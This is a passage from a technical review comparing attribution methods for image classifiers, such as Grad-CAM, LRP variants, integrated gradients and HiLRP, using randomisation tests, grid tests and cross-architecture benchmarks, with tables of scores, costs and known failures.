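where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this test.

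They also show that randomising the later layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The same regions therefore tend to dominate before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. Randomising one convolution in ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful attribution map should not have changed much either.

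Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map depends on the parameters at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

That is a fair limit on the test, but z-plus also did poorly when Sixt and colleagues left the network intact and explained a random class instead of the correct one. The converging methods gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Randomisation can't explain that result. Z-plus maps may still show which regions the network responds to, but they are poor evidence of why it chose one class over another.

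*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the final maps. After full randomisation of the parameters, the routes had changed about as much as the measure allows for two random networks, but the maps from its version of alpha-beta LRP on a vision transformer still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. The parameters therefore affect the backward calculation, but much of that effect disappears in the final map.

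### Controlled tests with grids and hand-set weights

The grid test by Rao and colleagues, in which each of four images has its own disconnected classification head, also exposes a fault in Grad-CAM. When they put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and computed attributions for the top-left head, Grad-CAM highlighted both images, even though the bottom-right image has no connection to that head.

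Grad-CAM makes this error because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 in those two corners and 0 in the others, and the gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a score of 1. Gradient times input correctly gives them 4 and 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect on this test, and occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly because it credits a pixel whenever a random mask leaves it visible along with a useful one.

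In a second test, one ordinary classifier receives the whole grid, and a method should place its positive scores on the image of the chosen class. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did this poorly when applied to the pixels. But they did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is normally applied. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last part of the network.

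Blurring the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients also closed the gap. For gradient times input, blurring helped on VGG19 but not on a version with batch normalisation, where the maps were much less useful. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions.

LRP did best overall in the second test when used with the right rule. With the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, values of γ up to 0.01 gave poor results, while 0.1, 0.25 and the z-plus limit gave good ones. This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues for VGG-16: the later layers can still direct the attribution to the right quarter of the grid even if they no longer affect its details.

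On the hand-set networks of Zhang and colleagues, the results of three methods depended on the user's settings. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test with the true background colour as the baseline but failed with black, even though the background was nearly black (20 out of 255 in each colour channel). LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

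### Attribution quality across vision models

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed a removal test that allows comparisons between networks. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record how far the class score falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution inside each patch. Before the test, they fine-tune the network with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that it has been trained on images with gaps. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%.

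Of the methods that work on a standard ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline did best, with a correlation of only 0.25. Grad-CAM also did fairly well, while SmoothGrad's averaging made the results worse. Taking absolute values hurt the better methods, which agrees with the randomisation results in showing that the sign of an attribution carries information.

The network mattered as much as the method:

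- Attributions were better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and worst on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- They became worse as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and mostly worse in a wider ResNet-50.
- Removing batch normalisation improved every method tested, and removing the remaining biases improved almost all of them further.
- Explaining the class score before the final softmax was better than explaining the probability after it.

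The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across the three architectures. The results don't isolate the effect of the activation function, because ViT-B/16 differs from VGG-16 in attention, normalisation and skip connections as well as in using GELU.

BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, scored 0.80, far above any method's score on ResNet-50, but was only 68% accurate. The test suits such a network unusually well. It measures the effect of removing one patch, so occlusion with the same patches would score a perfect 1 by construction. The results therefore show which methods that need little compute best approximate occlusion, which is useful but not the same as faithfulness in general.

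### Fourteen methods on ten architectures

Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 earlier methods with their own, HiLRP, on two convolutional networks and eight transformers. The table gives Pointing Game scores, the share of top-scoring pixels that fell on the object. The last column covers all the networks they ran each method on.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | MaxViT-S | Range |
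|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | 0.48–0.64 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54–0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70–0.97 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.66–0.96 |
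| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68–0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80–0.94 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.78–0.98 |
| HiLRP | – | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.70–0.98 |

Grad-CAM was excellent on several networks but scored only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, worse than a randomly chosen point. Nishankar and colleagues say this is because the network's linear attention leaves no spatial feature map at the end. But Grad-CAM did return a map, so some grid of features must have been available. The problem may instead be what the layer contains or which layer was chosen.

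The gradient and perturbation methods ran on every network, but their scores varied widely between networks. Nishankar and colleagues report a variation of up to 0.3, but in their table it is 0.36 for the plain gradient and 0.14 for LIME. A method that runs on every network may therefore work much better on some architectures than on others.

HiLRP had the highest average on the transformers, 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP and 0.86 for LIME. Its scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 across the same eight networks, while LIME's stayed between 0.80 and 0.90, so the claim that HiLRP also had the smallest spread doesn't match the table.

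With only 100 images per network in the full benchmark, a score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09. HiLRP's developers also ran the comparison, so small leads for HiLRP deserve little weight.

The Shapley comparison used 50 images and covered five methods:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
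| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the test can't separate HiLRP from Grad-CAM on Swin or PVT, or clearly separate HiLRP from SmoothGrad on EfficientViT. It does confirm that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, which gives stronger evidence of that failure than the localisation score alone.

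Nishankar and colleagues dismiss another common measure, Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the scores of sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, because its averages ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, well within the typical spread of 0.23 between images. That spread overstates the uncertainty in the averages, which is only about 0.02 because each covers 100 images. But correlations this close to zero would be of little practical use even if they were exact.

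### One transformer, with tuned settings

*Playing the Network Backward* tunes every method that has settings, which makes the comparison fairer to the earlier ones. It tries 2,021 configurations on 50 images, then tests the chosen ones on 565 others. The paper's own method, the Routing Game, treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose where relevance goes. With default settings, it reproduces alpha-beta LRP on ReLU networks. Lowering a "temperature" setting concentrates relevance on the strongest routes.

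The results below are for ViT-B/16, with settings chosen for localisation. Pixel flipping is a removal test, and sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Lower scores are better for both.

| Method | Share of relevance on the object | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 8.08 | 1.29 | 0.02 |
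| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 7.02 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.64 | 6.64 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 6.43 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | 7.50 | 0.90 | 6.71 |
| Routing Game, default | 0.51 | 6.97 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.71 | 7.48 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

AttnLRP did best at pixel flipping. The tuned Routing Game placed the most relevance on the object, but tuning made it worse at pixel flipping and much more sensitive to small changes. This is good evidence that a map can match the object's outline better while describing the network less well.

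The Routing Game also had the highest localisation scores on VGG-16 (0.69, against 0.61 for the epsilon rule) and ResNet-50 (0.72, against 0.71 for the gamma rule). It still scored highest on a second set of photographs with its original settings, even though the other methods were retuned.

KernelSHAP had the best Pointing Game score, 0.96, partly because it gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution and the test counted a hit if any pixel in the top segment lay on the object. When the test instead used one random pixel from that segment, KernelSHAP no longer had the best score.

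Scores from different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. The plain gradient's Pointing Game score on a ViT-B network was 0.65 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues but 0.36 here. The two benchmarks used different images and pretrained weights, and may have processed the gradient differently.

### Requirements, guarantees, cost and known failures

The costs below are typical figures from the experiments in this and earlier sections. "Pass" means one run through the network, forward or backward.

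| Method | Requirements | Guarantee | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Differentiable network | Implementation invariance | 1 backward pass | Zero where the output is flat; noisy |
| Gradient times input | Differentiable network | Implementation invariance; completeness only in special cases, such as bias-free ReLU networks | 1 backward pass | Sudden jumps; scores cancel at normalisation layers |
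| SmoothGrad | Differentiable network; meaningful noisy inputs | Implementation invariance | About 50 backward passes | Worse than unsmoothed maps in the patch-deletion test |
| Integrated gradients | Continuous network, differentiable almost everywhere; baseline | Completeness and implementation invariance | 20–300 gradient computations, sometimes more | Depends on baseline; misses jumps from hard routing |
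| Guided backpropagation | ReLU | None of those above | 1 backward pass | Barely reacts to class or later layers |
| Grad-CAM | Spatial feature map; gradients above it | Matches class activation mapping on suitable networks, up to scale and negative values | 1 partial backward pass | Coarse; can highlight disconnected objects; poor on EfficientViT |
| Attention rollout | Explicit attention weights | Shares for each final token add up to 1 | 1 forward pass | Same map for every class; ignores feed-forward layers |
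| DeepLIFT | Rule for each nonlinear operation; baseline | Completeness, with suitable rules | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | No implementation invariance; products need their own rule |
| LRP-0 and epsilon | Rule for each layer; activation function that passes through zero | Conservation, apart from biases and ε | 1 modified backward pass | Unstable when contributions cancel; noisy |
| LRP with z-plus | Rule for each layer; suits non-negative activations | Conservation, apart from biases | 1 modified backward pass | Converges to one map for all classes; depends on implementation |
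| AttnLRP and CP-LRP | Rules for attention, normalisation and gates | Conservation at some operations | 1 modified backward pass | AttnLRP loses relevance at softmax; CP-LRP ignores queries and keys |
| DynamicLRP | Rule for each operation in the computation graph | Aims at conservation, apart from biases | 1 modified backward pass, slower than a gradient | Missing rules for new fused operations |
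| HiLRP | User labels each module with one of four types | Conservation at tokens, approximate at pixels | 1 modified backward pass | Up to 87% of the score missing at pixels; depends on γ |
| Occlusion | Model outputs; baseline | Each score is a real change in output | 1 forward pass per patch | Misses joint effects; unfamiliar images |
| LIME | Model outputs; segments | None in its usual form | 1,000–5,000 forward passes | Depends on segments and random samples |
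| RISE | Model outputs | None of those above | 1,000–8,000 forward passes | Irrelevant pixels share credit with relevant ones |
| Shapley values, by sampling | Model outputs; baseline | Completeness and, for exact values, implementation invariance | 256 forward passes per random order of 256 patches | High cost; unfamiliar images |
| Information bottleneck | Access to a hidden layer; gradients above it; activation statistics | Zero-bit regions are unnecessary at that layer if the masked network keeps its prediction | 100 noisy runs with gradients | Depends on layer and β; no negative scores |
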